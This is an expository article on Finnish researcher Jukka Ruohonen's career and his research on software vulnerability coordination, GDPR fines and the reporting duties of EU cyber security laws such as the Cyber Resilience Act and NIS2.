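# Jukka Ruohonen: career and research on software security and EU technology law

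## Career in Turku and Sønderborg, collaborators and publishing record

Jukka Ruohonen is a Finnish researcher who studies software security and European Union technology law. He received his doctorate from the University of Turku in 2022 and is an assistant professor at the University of Southern Denmark's Sønderborg campus. In much of his work, he collects software records, such as bug reports and entries in security databases, and uses statistics to look for patterns in them. In most of the rest, he compares EU laws to find where they overlap or conflict. A small part of his work is about artificial intelligence, mainly how it is regulated.

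### Terms and laws

A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker can use to breach security. Vulnerability coordination is the work of disclosing, identifying, scoring, patching and announcing a vulnerability across several organisations. The finder tells the vendor, the vendor writes a correction (a patch), and others catalogue the bug and warn users. This work relies on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers and CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) scores. A CVE is the public identifier given to a known vulnerability, and the American non-profit MITRE is primarily responsible for the scheme (Ruohonen, 2026, *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*). The CVSS is a standard score, from 0 to 10, for how severe a vulnerability is.

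Four EU laws recur in his papers. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, and it gives the strongest protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion. NIS2, a directive of 2022, covers the cyber security of critical infrastructure and other important organisations. Each member state has to write this directive into national law, whereas the other three laws are regulations and apply directly.

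The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software and covers practically every product that connects to a network, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024). The act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The remaining requirements, including patching, follow on 11 December 2027, according to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a paper on flaws that companies know about but have not fixed.

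The AI Act, also from 2024, is the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. It is strictest about high-risk systems, such as AI for sensitive uses like recruitment. Lawmakers have since postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, gives both dates.

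One more term belongs to academic publishing. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, before or without peer review.

### The doctorate

Ruohonen wrote his dissertation, *Essays on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (2022), at Turku's Department of Computing. Ville Leppänen of Turku and Sami Hyrynsalmi, by then at Lappeenranta University of Technology, supervised it. Mathias Ekstedt of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Kimmo Halunen of the University of Oulu reviewed it. Tommi Mikkonen of the University of Jyväskylä was the opponent, the outside examiner who questions the candidate at the defence.

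Ruohonen's dissertation is article-based, which in Finland means a set of papers with an introductory essay that connects them. The ten papers were published between 2015 and 2020, five in journals and five at conferences. Two deal with how people disclose vulnerabilities, three with coordination itself, three with how the number of vulnerabilities in a product grows over time, and two with automating parts of the work. Ruohonen wrote four of the papers alone. Leppänen co-authored the other six, and Hyrynsalmi co-authored five of those.

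The essay also gives some idea of his training. Ruohonen places himself in scientific realism and positivism, treating coordination as something real that a researcher can measure from outside. His main tool is regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity changes with others. His thesis is nonetheless social, in that he argues that the diverging interests of the people involved are the main thing slowing coordination, and technology is only secondary.

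The ten papers were a selection from his work, as Ruohonen was an experienced author well before he received his doctorate. The entry *Jukka Ruohonen* in a bibliography of computer scientists lists 44 journal and conference papers from 2015 to 2021 alone, on subjects as varied as malware networks, the boards of Finnish software companies and video game sales.

### The move to Denmark

The date of Ruohonen's move to Sønderborg has to be inferred from the addresses on his papers, which place it between March 2023 and May 2024. He was still in Turku in early 2023. *Reflections on the Data Governance Act* (Ruohonen and Mickelsson, 2023) gives his address as Turku's Faculty of Technology and names the Strategic Research Council at the Academy of Finland as the funder. *A Note on the Proposed Law for Improving the Transparency* (2023), a working paper on political advertising first posted in March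 2023, gives the same address. By May 2024 he was using a Danish address, both in *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024), which he wrote alone, and in *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024), a conference paper with Hjerppe and von Zastrow.

The method is rough because an address belongs to one version of a paper, and authors can change it when they revise. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of public opinion about recommender systems, first went online in February 2023, when Ruohonen was in Turku, but its later version has the Sønderborg address. The Turku addresses also don't include a job title, so they don't show what posts he held there.

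One official record could mislead anybody trying to date the move. The University of Southern Denmark, under *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*, lists Ruohonen as a supervisor of Kalle Hjerppe's doctoral work from 1 January 2019 to 24 April 2026. Hjerppe was a doctoral student at Turku, though, and the papers of early 2023 show Ruohonen there too, so the start date must refer to the supervision and not to the Danish job. (It also means that he was supervising a doctoral student three years before he finished his own doctorate.)

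The same record lists him at the Center for Industrial Software, part of the university's Maersk Mc-Kinney Moller Institute. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *About Centre for Industrial Software (CIS)*, the founders signed the agreement to establish the centre on 1 December 2022, with money from two local donors, the Bitten & Mads Clausens Fond and the manufacturer LINAK, and from the municipality of Sønderborg; the first software engineering students arrived on 1 September 2023. The centre was therefore building up its staff at about the time Ruohonen came, which is consistent with the date range for his arrival but doesn't narrow it.

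Ruohonen was still affiliated with Sønderborg in the spring of 2026. He gave his address there on a February 2026 paper about the EU's vulnerability database, and the supervision record runs to that April. The evidence for his rank is weaker, because the Internet Policy Review author profile that lists him as an assistant professor, *Jukka Ruohonen*, is undated.

### Collaborators

By May 2025, Ruohonen had posted 58 papers on a public preprint server. He was the sole author of 26 and the first author of another 31. Hjerppe was the first author of the remaining one, a 2019 paper on turning the GDPR into software requirements.

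In the first years, Ruohonen regularly wrote with his supervisor, Leppänen, who co-authored nine of the 58 publications, all published between 2017 and 2019. These are mostly on technical subjects, such as how websites track visitors, how they load scripts from other sites, and how quickly web servers adopt new releases of the programming language PHP. Hyrynsalmi mainly co-authored the vulnerability papers that went into Ruohonen's dissertation.

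Hjerppe is Ruohonen's most lasting collaborator, appearing on eight of the 58, from 2019 to 2025. Their work together continued across the move, starting with the GDPR and the fines under it, then turning to data breaches and how companies talk about them, and then to the overlap between the GDPR and the CRA. Kalle Rindell, another Turku colleague, worked with Ruohonen on automated testing of the Linux kernel in 2019 and on flaws in Python packages in 2021. In 2025, the two wrote a paper with Simone Busetti on how the EU manages cyber security crises.

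Between 2020 and early 2023 Ruohonen worked mostly alone, and mostly on politics and media, with papers on online propaganda, press freedom, digital sovereignty and the readability of EU policy documents. When he did work with a co-author on a legal subject, the work could be divided quite unevenly. In their paper on the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on sharing and reusing data, Ruohonen and Sini Mickelsson, of Turku's law faculty, state that Ruohonen wrote the first draft and Mickelsson reviewed it and added some legal insights. Ruohonen's doctorate is in software technology, which is relevant when he interprets statutes.

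In Denmark, Ruohonen began working with a new group of collaborators. He and Mubashrah Saddiqa have studied faults in C programs, malicious uploads to software repositories and the psychology of insider threats. With Adam Alami he measured how long Linux developers take to fix bugs that an update introduced. He, Alami and Gaurav Choudhary surveyed who pays for the security of open source software. With Qusai Ramadan he has written about vulnerabilities in PHP packages and how a vulnerability in one piece of open source software spreads to others. He has worked on the CRA with Eun-Young Kang, whose work is also listed in the output of the University of Southern Denmark's *SDU Center for Industrial Software*. In 2025 he, Kang and Ramadan matched the act's requirements to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques and the defences against them.

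Paul Timmers, who is at KU Leuven and Oxford, belongs to neither group. His two papers with Ruohonen are about EU policy. One is the paper on the CRA, and the other is an early assessment of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme for digital technology.

### Preprints and reviewed papers

Anyone who looks for Ruohonen's work online finds a great many preprints marked "submitted", and might conclude that little of it gets through peer review. The 58 papers allow a check, because he attaches a short comment to each about where it stands. Sorted by those comments and by the date of posting, they look like this:

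| Status in Ruohonen's comment | Posted October 2017 to May 2024 | Posted June 2024 to May 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a journal, conference or workshop | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Submitted, resubmitted or under review | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Withdrawn from review | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 19 | 58 |

The impression that Ruohonen's papers are unpublished comes almost entirely from the newest ones. He posts a manuscript when he submits it to a journal or conference, so it looks unpublished for the following months. Of the 39 older papers, 30 list a place of publication.

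The comments also become outdated. At least six of the 22 waiting papers have since been published. They include the paper with Rindell and Busetti, published in *Computers & Security*, and the comparison of the CRA and the GDPR, which the University of Southern Denmark lists as a peer-reviewed workshop paper from September 2025. Counting those six, 38 of the 58 papers, or about two thirds, have a known place of publication.

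Sixteen of the remaining 20 were still pending, as far as the bibliography shows. Five of these seem to have stalled, since he posted them between 2018 and 2023, and one carries a comment that it has been under review since November 2017. He withdrew two others from peer review, one on measures of press freedom and one on police access to data across borders, citing a lack of time for both. The last two are the working paper on political advertising, which he keeps updating, and a piece on the funding of European journalism that he describes only as revised.

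Internet Policy Review's profile of Ruohonen credits him with "nearly eighty" peer-reviewed articles, more than the 58 papers on the preprint server, which holds only part of his output. The bibliography entry *Jukka Ruohonen* lists 98 items from 2015 to 2025: 17 journal articles, 45 conference and workshop papers, 34 preprints and two datasets. Half of the 62 journal and conference papers are missing from the preprint server. Fourteen of the missing papers date from 2015 and 2016, before he had posted any of the 58.

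The bibliography, in turn, undercounts his publications. Seven of its 34 "preprints" appeared in a journal or at a conference or workshop, as his comments on them show; it seems not to cover outlets such as the *International Cybersecurity Law Review* and *SN Social Sciences*. It also lacks an article on public procurement of cyber security in the *European Journal for Security Research*, which *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) cites. Adding these eight to the 62 gives 70. The few still missing from "nearly eighty" are probably more articles in law and social science journals, along with papers from 2026, and the figure is believable.

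Some of these papers overlap, so the number of separate studies is smaller. The work on GDPR fines first appeared at a workshop in 2020 and then, in extended form, in the journal *Information Systems*, and Ruohonen warned of substantial overlap between the two. Most of the reviewed papers are conference and workshop papers, which tend to be short. This is normal in computer science, where conferences review submissions and often matter as much as journals. Preprints may also differ from the published text. Ruohonen notes a divergence in his paper on online disinformation and street protests, where the publisher's embargo kept him from posting the final version.

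Some of the papers that matter most for his legal work have no printed version in the bibliography. They include the study of algorithmic fairness under EU law, the literature review on NIS2, and the paper with Timmers on the CRA, all from late 2024. The public versions of these three have not passed peer review, so readers have to judge the arguments themselves.

Ruohonen has recently begun to argue in public as well. In November 2025, the website of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, published his *Vulnerability Counts* (2025), a reply to Andrew Meneely and Brandon Keller. They had written that nobody should judge the security of software by counting its vulnerabilities. Ruohonen had made the same argument before them and wanted to add some nuance. He gave no references, saying that interested readers could easily find his research.

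## Statistical studies of software vulnerabilities and data protection fines

In most of his statistical papers, Ruohonen takes a set of public records and calculates a number for each case, usually a count or a delay in days. He then fits a regression to see which features of the cases are associated with higher or lower numbers.

### From discovery to advisory

In his dissertation, Ruohonen takes the dates of two events in the handling of a vulnerability, such as its disclosure to the vendor and its publication, and subtracts one from the other:

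φ = t_z − t_y

Here t_y is the date of the earlier event and t_z the date of the later one. The best possible value is zero.

An invented flaw that moves at the median pace of his datasets shows what he measures. A researcher finds it on 1 March and tells the vendor on 3 March, and the vendor replies on 4 March. The flaw becomes public on 5 April, and suppose it gets its CVE identifier that day. On 20 April it appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the catalogue run by the American standards agency NIST, and a day later the database adds a CVSS severity score. The vendor also issues a security advisory, a notice telling users about the flaw and the patch. Each gap between two of these dates is a possible φ. (No real flaw need follow this calendar, since the medians come from different samples.)

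### The dissertation's claims

From the dissertation's four themes (disclosure, coordination, growth over time and automation), Ruohonen draws five claims:

- Institutions, informal norms and economic incentives shape vulnerability coordination, so technical factors alone cannot explain it.
- Coordination has been relatively fast and efficient.
- The obstacles to it are mainly social and economic.
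- The number of vulnerabilities grows over time in regular patterns that reflect more than technical factors.
- Automation can make coordination more efficient.

Ruohonen states that vulnerability disclosure was efficient when it worked. His evidence comes from the Exploit Database, an archive of code that demonstrates vulnerabilities, and runs from the 1990s to the mid-2010s. Across 987 cases, the median time from telling the vendor to publication was 33 days. Discoverers took a median of two days to contact the vendor, and vendors took one day to reply. These figures exclude cases in which the vendor neither replied nor released a patch, so they measure only the speed of successful disclosures.

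Ruohonen's figure for patches is also inconsistent. He writes in the text that patches arrived a median of four days after publication, but in his chart he defines the gap as the publication date minus the patch date, which would put the typical patch four days before publication.

The failures are the main evidence for the claim about obstacles. When Ruohonen and his co-authors read the same records qualitatively, they found vendors who would not take part, quarrels between vendors and discoverers, and products too old for anyone to support. Many of the flaws never got a patch. Another paper covers warnings sent to vendors by the American computer emergency response team, which coordinates serious vulnerabilities. Vendors released patches within about a week, but again the data covered only vendors that agreed to participate.

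Ruohonen admits that the evidence for automation is mixed. In one experiment, a program classified exploits by whether they targeted web vulnerabilities, and adding topics extracted from the text raised its accuracy from 79% to as much as 92%. In another, he tried to match vulnerability descriptions automatically to standard categories of programming weakness, but fewer than a quarter of the matches agreed with those found by a simple search for the category's identifier.

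### Delays in identifiers and severity scores

The most detailed test of the social explanation concerns CVE identifiers. Between 2008 and 2016, open source developers could request one on the public mailing list oss-security, and somebody from MITRE would reply with, for example, "use CVE-2016-6526". In *A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination*, Ruohonen, Rauti and colleagues (2020) matched about 16,000 messages from the list with the NVD, which gave them 5,780 CVEs discussed by 496 people. They measured how many days passed between a CVE's first mention on the list and when it appeared in the database.

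The median delay was 15 days, and about a tenth of the CVEs appeared on the same day. The mean was higher, at 77 days, because a tenth took more than 226 days and a few took over four years.

For each CVE the authors also recorded nearly fifty features. The messages about CVE-2008-4688, for instance, linked to six websites, including a bug tracker and a code repository. They then added the features to a regression in groups, using the logarithm of the delay, and noted how much of the variation each larger model explained:

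| Features in the model | Variation explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|
| Year, month and weekend | 24.0% |
| Also participants and messages | 25.0% |
| Also links and references to other sources | 27.6% |
| Also severity and type of weakness | 28.1% |

Calendar variables account for nearly all of the model's explanatory power. Ruohonen and his co-authors suspect that the years stand in for workload, since delays grew as requests piled up.

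A second method, quantile regression, estimates effects separately for typical and slow cases. Requests posted at a weekend took about two weeks longer at the median, while a link to a bug tracker was associated with a delay five to six days shorter. More participants were associated with longer delays, which the authors compare to too many cooks spoiling the broth. The median coefficient is 19.0 for the logarithm of the number of participants plus one. Going from one participant to three doubles that sum, which corresponds to about 13 more days (19.0 × ln 2). At the 90th percentile, which represents the slow cases, the coefficient is 372.2 and the same increase corresponds to about 258 more days.

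Ruohonen and colleagues rank the social factors above the technical ones. The table alone doesn't support ranking them above links and references, which add more. The ranking has better support in the slow cases, where participants and messages improve the model most, and in some single years. In 2013, participants and messages raise the share of variation explained from 7% to 32%. Severity and type of weakness add little either way. The "too many cooks" result doesn't show that extra people cause delay, because a confusing or controversial bug may attract more people and also take longer to process.

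In *A Look at the Time Delays in CVSS Vulnerability Scoring*, Ruohonen (2018) studied the delay between a CVE's publication in the NVD and its severity score. He used 88,090 vulnerabilities, downloaded in September 2017. Half received a score within a day, but the mean delay was 135 days. A regression on the year of publication and the components of the score explained 64% of the variation.

Nearly every coefficient in that model was statistically significant, including most of those for severity, but with so many cases even a trivial effect passes the usual test. Ruohonen therefore rejected the conclusion that severe bugs get their scores at a different speed. He ran a LASSO regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero unless they help prediction. The severity coefficients fell close to zero once the model included the year, so severity had seemed to matter only because it was correlated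 with the year.

The falling delays are harder to interpret. Ruohonen tentatively suggests that the database's staff had gone back to score old entries and had mostly finished. His sample also makes delays in recent years look shorter. A bug published in January 2017 could show a delay of at most about nine months by that September, and he had to leave out 2,218 entries without scores, many of them new and still waiting to be scored.

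### The S-shaped growth of vulnerabilities

The third paper deals with counts. With Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, Ruohonen took the security advisories for numerous releases of Red Hat Linux and Microsoft Windows and added them up over each release's life. They wanted to see whether the totals followed an S-shaped curve, as earlier researchers had found. They fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz. In its standard form, the logistic curve is:

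N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of advisories up to time t, K is the final total, m is the moment of fastest growth and r sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a release ends up with 100 advisories, growth peaks after 24 months and r is 0.15 per month. After 12 months the exponent is −0.15 × (12 − 24) = 1.8, and e^1.8 is about 6.05, so the total is 100 / 7.05, or about 14. The same calculation gives about 3 at release, 50 after two years, 86 after three and 97 after four. About 36 advisories appear in each of the second and third years, compared with about 12 in each of the first and fourth.

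Logistic and Gompertz curves both fitted well, and the Gompertz was better for many of the products. A logistic curve starts to flatten at half the final total and a Gompertz curve at about 37%, so growth tended to slow before the halfway mark. Among the exceptions was Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4.6, which suited a straight line, but its record covers only about eight months, which left little time for growth to slow.

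Ruohonen's explanation is that people lose interest in a product as it ages. Users leave, and researchers and attackers have less reason to search it for flaws. His study of about 1,600 add-ons for the WordPress publishing system fits this explanation, since the widely installed ones had more known vulnerabilities. He acknowledges that the growth curves can't confirm it. They would have the same shape if the easy flaws ran out, or if the vendor wound down its support and issued fewer advisories. Ordinary bug fixes followed similar curves, so the pattern isn't specific to security.

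Ruohonen tested whether a model could use a Python package's past releases to predict whether its current release is vulnerable. The model was right 99% of the time, but many of the vulnerabilities had affected every earlier release, which made prediction easier.

### Later work on vulnerability records

Newer studies with larger datasets make the claim about speed seem less general. In *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025) followed over 84,000 vulnerabilities across 28 ecosystems, such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu. The routes were complex and the delays were long, but the delays did not correlate well with the number of ecosystems on a route. A bug can therefore reach a central database quickly and still take a long time to reach everyone who distributes the affected code.

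*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study by other researchers, also reports less favourable results. It found that vulnerabilities' lifespans grew by an average of 85% over the study period, and that the number of vulnerable packages rose by an average of 98% a year, compared with 25% for all packages.

Ruohonen also studied Red Hat again in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), whose data he published with Abdullahi and Tiwari. The data come from an archive of the company's VEX files from August 2025. VEX is a machine-readable format in which a vendor states which products a vulnerability affects. Researchers can use it to follow patches for individual products and the components inside them, which allows a finer analysis than the 2015 paper's counts of advisories.

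In early 2026, Ruohonen examined two groups of entries in the European Union Vulnerability Database, which NIS2 requires: 1,510 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, and 1,291 that European authorities had coordinated. The paper gives the collection date as 15 December 2026, which must be a misprint because the paper appeared ten months earlier. He used descriptive statistics and no regression, since nobody had studied the database before.

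The exploited vulnerabilities were severe, with median CVSS scores above eight. Their median score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, was also high, at 73%. Both scores were lower for the vulnerabilities that European authorities had coordinated.

Very few public authorities were active. Spain's cyber security institute, INCIBE, had handled more vulnerabilities than all the others combined. Poland's team came second, and Finland and Slovakia had handled a few. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, accounted for only about 2.1%. The European entries had started only in late 2024 and were growing fast, so this pattern may not last.

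No vulnerability belonged to both groups. Ruohonen takes this as a sign that the European authorities were not yet assessing whether attackers were exploiting the flaws they coordinated. It could also reflect how entries get into the database, since many of the exploited vulnerabilities came from large vendors such as Microsoft or through MITRE.

### Limits of public records

The dissertation covers only published vulnerabilities. This excludes flaws that criminals or intelligence agencies keep secret and those that developers fix without telling anyone. Nobody knows how many such flaws exist, so the data can't show what share of all vulnerabilities people disclose or handle quickly.

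In the limitations section, Ruohonen discusses three kinds of validity, including external validity, which is whether results hold beyond the sample. He considers this generally unattainable for case studies like his, and aims instead for results that support a theory about coordination. For example, the mailing list stopped issuing CVEs in February 2017, so its delays may be a poor guide to delays under later arrangements.

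The construct validity of Ruohonen's studies, meaning whether their numbers measure what he says they do, depends on what organisations happen to log. The mailing list study, for instance, can't show whether MITRE already knew of a bug through another channel or how long a request waited for its first answer. Dates in databases can also mislead. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) points out that the European database dates an exploited vulnerability from when it was added to a catalogue of such flaws, which happens after the first attack. The American catalogue of exploited flaws began only in November 2021, so older flaws could only be added late, and their delays look longer than they were.

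Internal validity is about whether causal conclusions are justified. Ruohonen is less worried about this, because most of the papers don't attempt causal analysis and he checked the main regressions with several methods. That is a fair defence of the individual papers, but the dissertation's broader claims are partly causal. Ruohonen claims that incentives shape coordination, but none of the regressions measures an incentive directly. The qualitative evidence of reluctant vendors supports that claim better than the statistics do.

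### Fines under the GDPR

Ruohonen and Hjerppe applied the same method to enforcement of the GDPR. National authorities impose the fines, and the EU had no common database of their decisions, so *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) draws on a tracker run by an international law firm. Ruohonen and Hjerppe kept the 154 cases with a usable official document, about 72% of the total, and translated the documents into English with Google Translate. For the extended version, *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, they collected 294 decisions in September 2020. Most of the fines were between about 400 and 163,000 euros, and a few were in the millions.

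The authorities cited three articles most often: Article 5 on the general principles of data protection, Article 6 on the lawful grounds for using personal data, and Article 32 on security. In the larger sample, 67% of the decisions cited Article 5, Article 6 or both. The authorities cited Article 13, on informing people about the use of their data, 31 times and never cited Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions.

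The authors then regressed the logarithm of the fine on the articles cited. In the larger sample, the articles alone explained 14% of the variation. Adding the country, year and sector raised this to 51%, although sector had no significant effect. The authors read the result as a sign of uneven enforcement across Europe. It is consistent with that, but the model omits company turnover and the number of people harmed, so some of the difference between countries may come from the cases each authority handled.

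Ruohonen and Hjerppe misread the logarithms in some of their conclusions about size. In the first study, Article 32 has a coefficient of 1.52, and they write that fines citing it were only about 1.5% higher. On a logarithmic scale, that coefficient means the fines were about 4.6 times as high (e^1.52), other things being equal. They also call the variation between articles modest because most coefficients lie between −5 and 5, but a coefficient of 5 would multiply a fine by about 148.

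The same mistake affects the predictions, which came from simple regression models trained on 80% of the decisions and tested on the rest. In the first study, the best models had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about four. For a fine of 10,000 euros, the model might predict 2,500 or 40,000. The extended version reports errors below 2 and converts them to less than ten euros, but they actually correspond to a factor of up to 7.4. The models are useful for estimating the order of magnitude of a fine, but they would not help a company much with its budget.

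The best predictors also differed, from basic information such as the country and the articles cited in the first study to the words of the decision in the second. The test sets had only about 30 and 60 decisions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines were the most studied part of GDPR enforcement and cited Ruohonen's work with Hjerppe as confirming how much authorities differ. Ruohonen and Hjerppe had warned that their predictions would fail if fines approached a billion euros. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts cumulative fines at about 7.1 billion euros by January 2026, more than half of it from Ireland. The largest fines concern international data transfers and consent to advertising rather than security breaches.

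A published fine may not be final. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine of 746 million euros because the authority had not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The court upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law and sent the case back to the authority. A dataset built from announced fines would still contain the full amount unless somebody corrected it.

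## Comparisons of EU cyber security laws and their reporting duties

In his legal papers, Ruohonen breaks the text of a law into separate requirements and compares them with another law or a technical framework, without using datasets or regressions. He treats requirements that have a counterpart as overlaps and the rest as gaps. He and his co-authors match the requirements by hand, so the results depend on how they interpret the wording.

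Comparing the texts of laws can show what a law explicitly requires, where two laws define similar things differently, and which terms lawmakers left undefined. It can't show how an authority or a court will interpret those terms, or what compliance costs a company.

### The CRA and the GDPR

In *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025) ask what the CRA would add for a product that processes personal data and already complies with the GDPR. They consider only the CRA's "essential requirements", which are listed in the act's annex.

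Both laws require confidentiality, integrity (protection against tampering) and availability. Both also require data minimisation (collecting only what the purpose needs), records of what happens to the data, a way to erase it, and security testing. The match isn't exact, because the CRA also covers non-personal data and extends integrity to commands, programs and settings. It also requires manufacturers to limit the harm their products can do to other networks, a duty the paper links to Mirai, a botnet of hijacked household and office devices.

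Seven requirements have no counterpart in the GDPR. Manufacturers must:

- ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- ship them with secure default settings;
- provide security updates, typically for at least five years;
- minimise the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could get in;
- use techniques that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit;
- keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the product;
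- coordinate vulnerabilities, with a policy on how people can disclose them.

The authors notice a slight conflict within this list, since attackers can target the automatic update function itself. They also ask who has to know of a vulnerability for it to count as "known", and suggest that the major international databases are a sufficient guide for now.

A requirement counts as "new" here if the GDPR does not state it explicitly. The GDPR already requires "appropriate" security that takes account of the state of the art, and a data protection authority could well decide that a company running software with a known vulnerability had failed to meet this requirement. The GDPR applies to whoever processes personal data and the CRA to whoever makes the product, so a manufacturer that never handles its customers' data could find even the overlapping requirements new. The authors consider the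 CRA's requirements not overly burdensome, but they have no figures from companies to support that.

### The CRA and ATT&CK

*An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan, 2025) compares the CRA with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It reuses the five overlaps and seven new requirements as 12 groups and assigns each of the catalogue's 44 countermeasures for enterprises to the group that fits it best.

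All but three of the ATT&CK countermeasures matched a requirement in the CRA. The exceptions were threat intelligence, a separate communication channel for use during an incident, and training for users. These concern how an organisation works, so their absence from a product law isn't surprising. ATT&CK's separate list for industrial control systems had the same gaps and one more, a category for attacks that countermeasures do little or nothing to stop. The paper links this category to residual risk, the risk that remains after every precaution. ATT&CK also has no counterpart to the CRA's requirements on data minimisation, data erasure and vulnerability coordination.

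The authors call the alignment very good and think it adds to the CRA's legitimacy, because the act requires measures that security specialists already know. However, their method made a high match rate likely, because confidentiality, integrity and availability form a single group that almost any countermeasure would fit. The authors tried to limit this by using the group only when no other was suitable. They recorded only four disagreements about the matches, but the two co-authors were reviewing Ruohonen's draft rather than making their own matches, which tends to raise agreement.

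### Who has to report what

The last of the seven new requirements, vulnerability coordination, comes with a reporting duty. Ruohonen and Timmers examined this duty in their paper on the CRA, which they revised in November 2025.

The CRA requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability only when someone is actively exploiting it, meaning that reliable evidence shows an attacker "has exploited" the flaw on somebody's system without the owner's permission. Good-faith testing doesn't count. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it doesn't have to report it, as long as nobody has exploited it.

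Ruohonen and Timmers compare this definition with the American catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw needs a CVE identifier and a clear remedy to enter that catalogue, but an attempted attack counts as exploitation, even if the target is a decoy computer. The CRA's definition requires neither an identifier nor a remedy, so a manufacturer may have to report a flaw in Europe before it qualifies for the American list. However, the CRA's words "has exploited" suggest that a failed attempt doesn't count in Europe.

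Manufacturers report to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where they have their main establishment. The CSIRT forwards the report to the CSIRTs of other member states where the product is available, and informs the market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. For software sold online, Ruohonen and Timmers assume that the report should reach every member state's CSIRT.

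Some governments and companies objected to this during the negotiations because they feared that details of unpatched flaws would spread too far. Lawmakers therefore allowed a CSIRT to delay sharing in exceptional circumstances, for instance when no other member state is affected or when sharing would create an imminent high risk. Ruohonen and Timmers find the conditions so loose that most cases could qualify in principle. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the Commission adopted a supplementary act on the grounds for delay on 11 December 2025, just after the paper's last revision.

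The authors mainly worry about underreporting. The CRA doesn't settle whose evidence has to be reliable, and a manufacturer that judges this alone may decide it has nothing to report. They also see a deterrent to staying silent, because authorities and other companies monitor attacks too, so a manufacturer that didn't report could later be found to have broken the law. The deterrent is weaker for open source foundations. They must also report, but the CRA exempts them from fines, and they may lack evidence of attacks because they mostly develop software and don't run it. The authors also regret that the CRA gives no legal protection to people who disclose vulnerabilities.

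### An example with the current deadlines

Suppose a Finnish company sells a router in Finland, Sweden and Germany. At 9:00 on Tuesday 6 October 2026, a customer sends it logs with signs of a break-in. By 15:00 the company is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the router. The reporting deadlines run from that point, according to *Manufacturers* (2026), guidance from NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre. The company has no workaround until it releases a patch on 20 October.

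| Report | Rule | Deadline in the example | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 7 October, 15:00 | Manufacturer, product, and member states where it is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 9 October, 15:00 | The flaw, its exploitation, and possible protective measures |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | 3 November | Severity, impact, attackers, and details of the fix |

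One of the company's two registered representatives files each report on ENISA's online platform. The Finnish centre receives it and forwards it to Sweden and Germany, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The company must also inform affected users without undue delay. All this would apply even if the router were an old model that no longer received updates.

The CRA also requires reports of severe incidents, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the company's updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the company submits the second report. If it submitted the second report on 9 October, the final report would be due by 9 November.

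Ruohonen and Timmers write that the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within two weeks, but they don't mention that this period starts only when a fix or workaround is available. The omission matters because the CRA's patching requirements don't apply until December 2027. Before then, a manufacturer that never produces a fix or workaround would never face the deadline for the final report, although the CSIRT can ask it for updates.

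### From incidents to crises

In *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025) compare the incidents that the CRA and NIS2 cover. They find four types:

| Type | Law | Definition in brief | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conventional" | NIS2 | Compromises data or services | Voluntary |
| Severe | CRA | Harms a product's ability to protect data or services, or lets malicious code run | Mandatory for manufacturers |
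| Significant | NIS2 | Causes severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Mandatory for the organisations covered |
| Large-scale | NIS2 | Exceeds one member state's capacity or significantly affects at least two | Mandatory by implication |

The definitions of severe and significant incidents also include events that could cause the harm they describe but haven't yet. The authors point out that companies had no guidance under NIS2 on how to decide which of these events qualify.

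In the EU, a cyber security crisis means a large-scale incident, and the threshold is high. In 2023, attackers compromised more than twenty Danish energy companies through a firewall flaw, and Denmark raised its threat level for the whole sector. Ruohonen and his co-authors still do not count the attacks as a crisis in the EU's sense.

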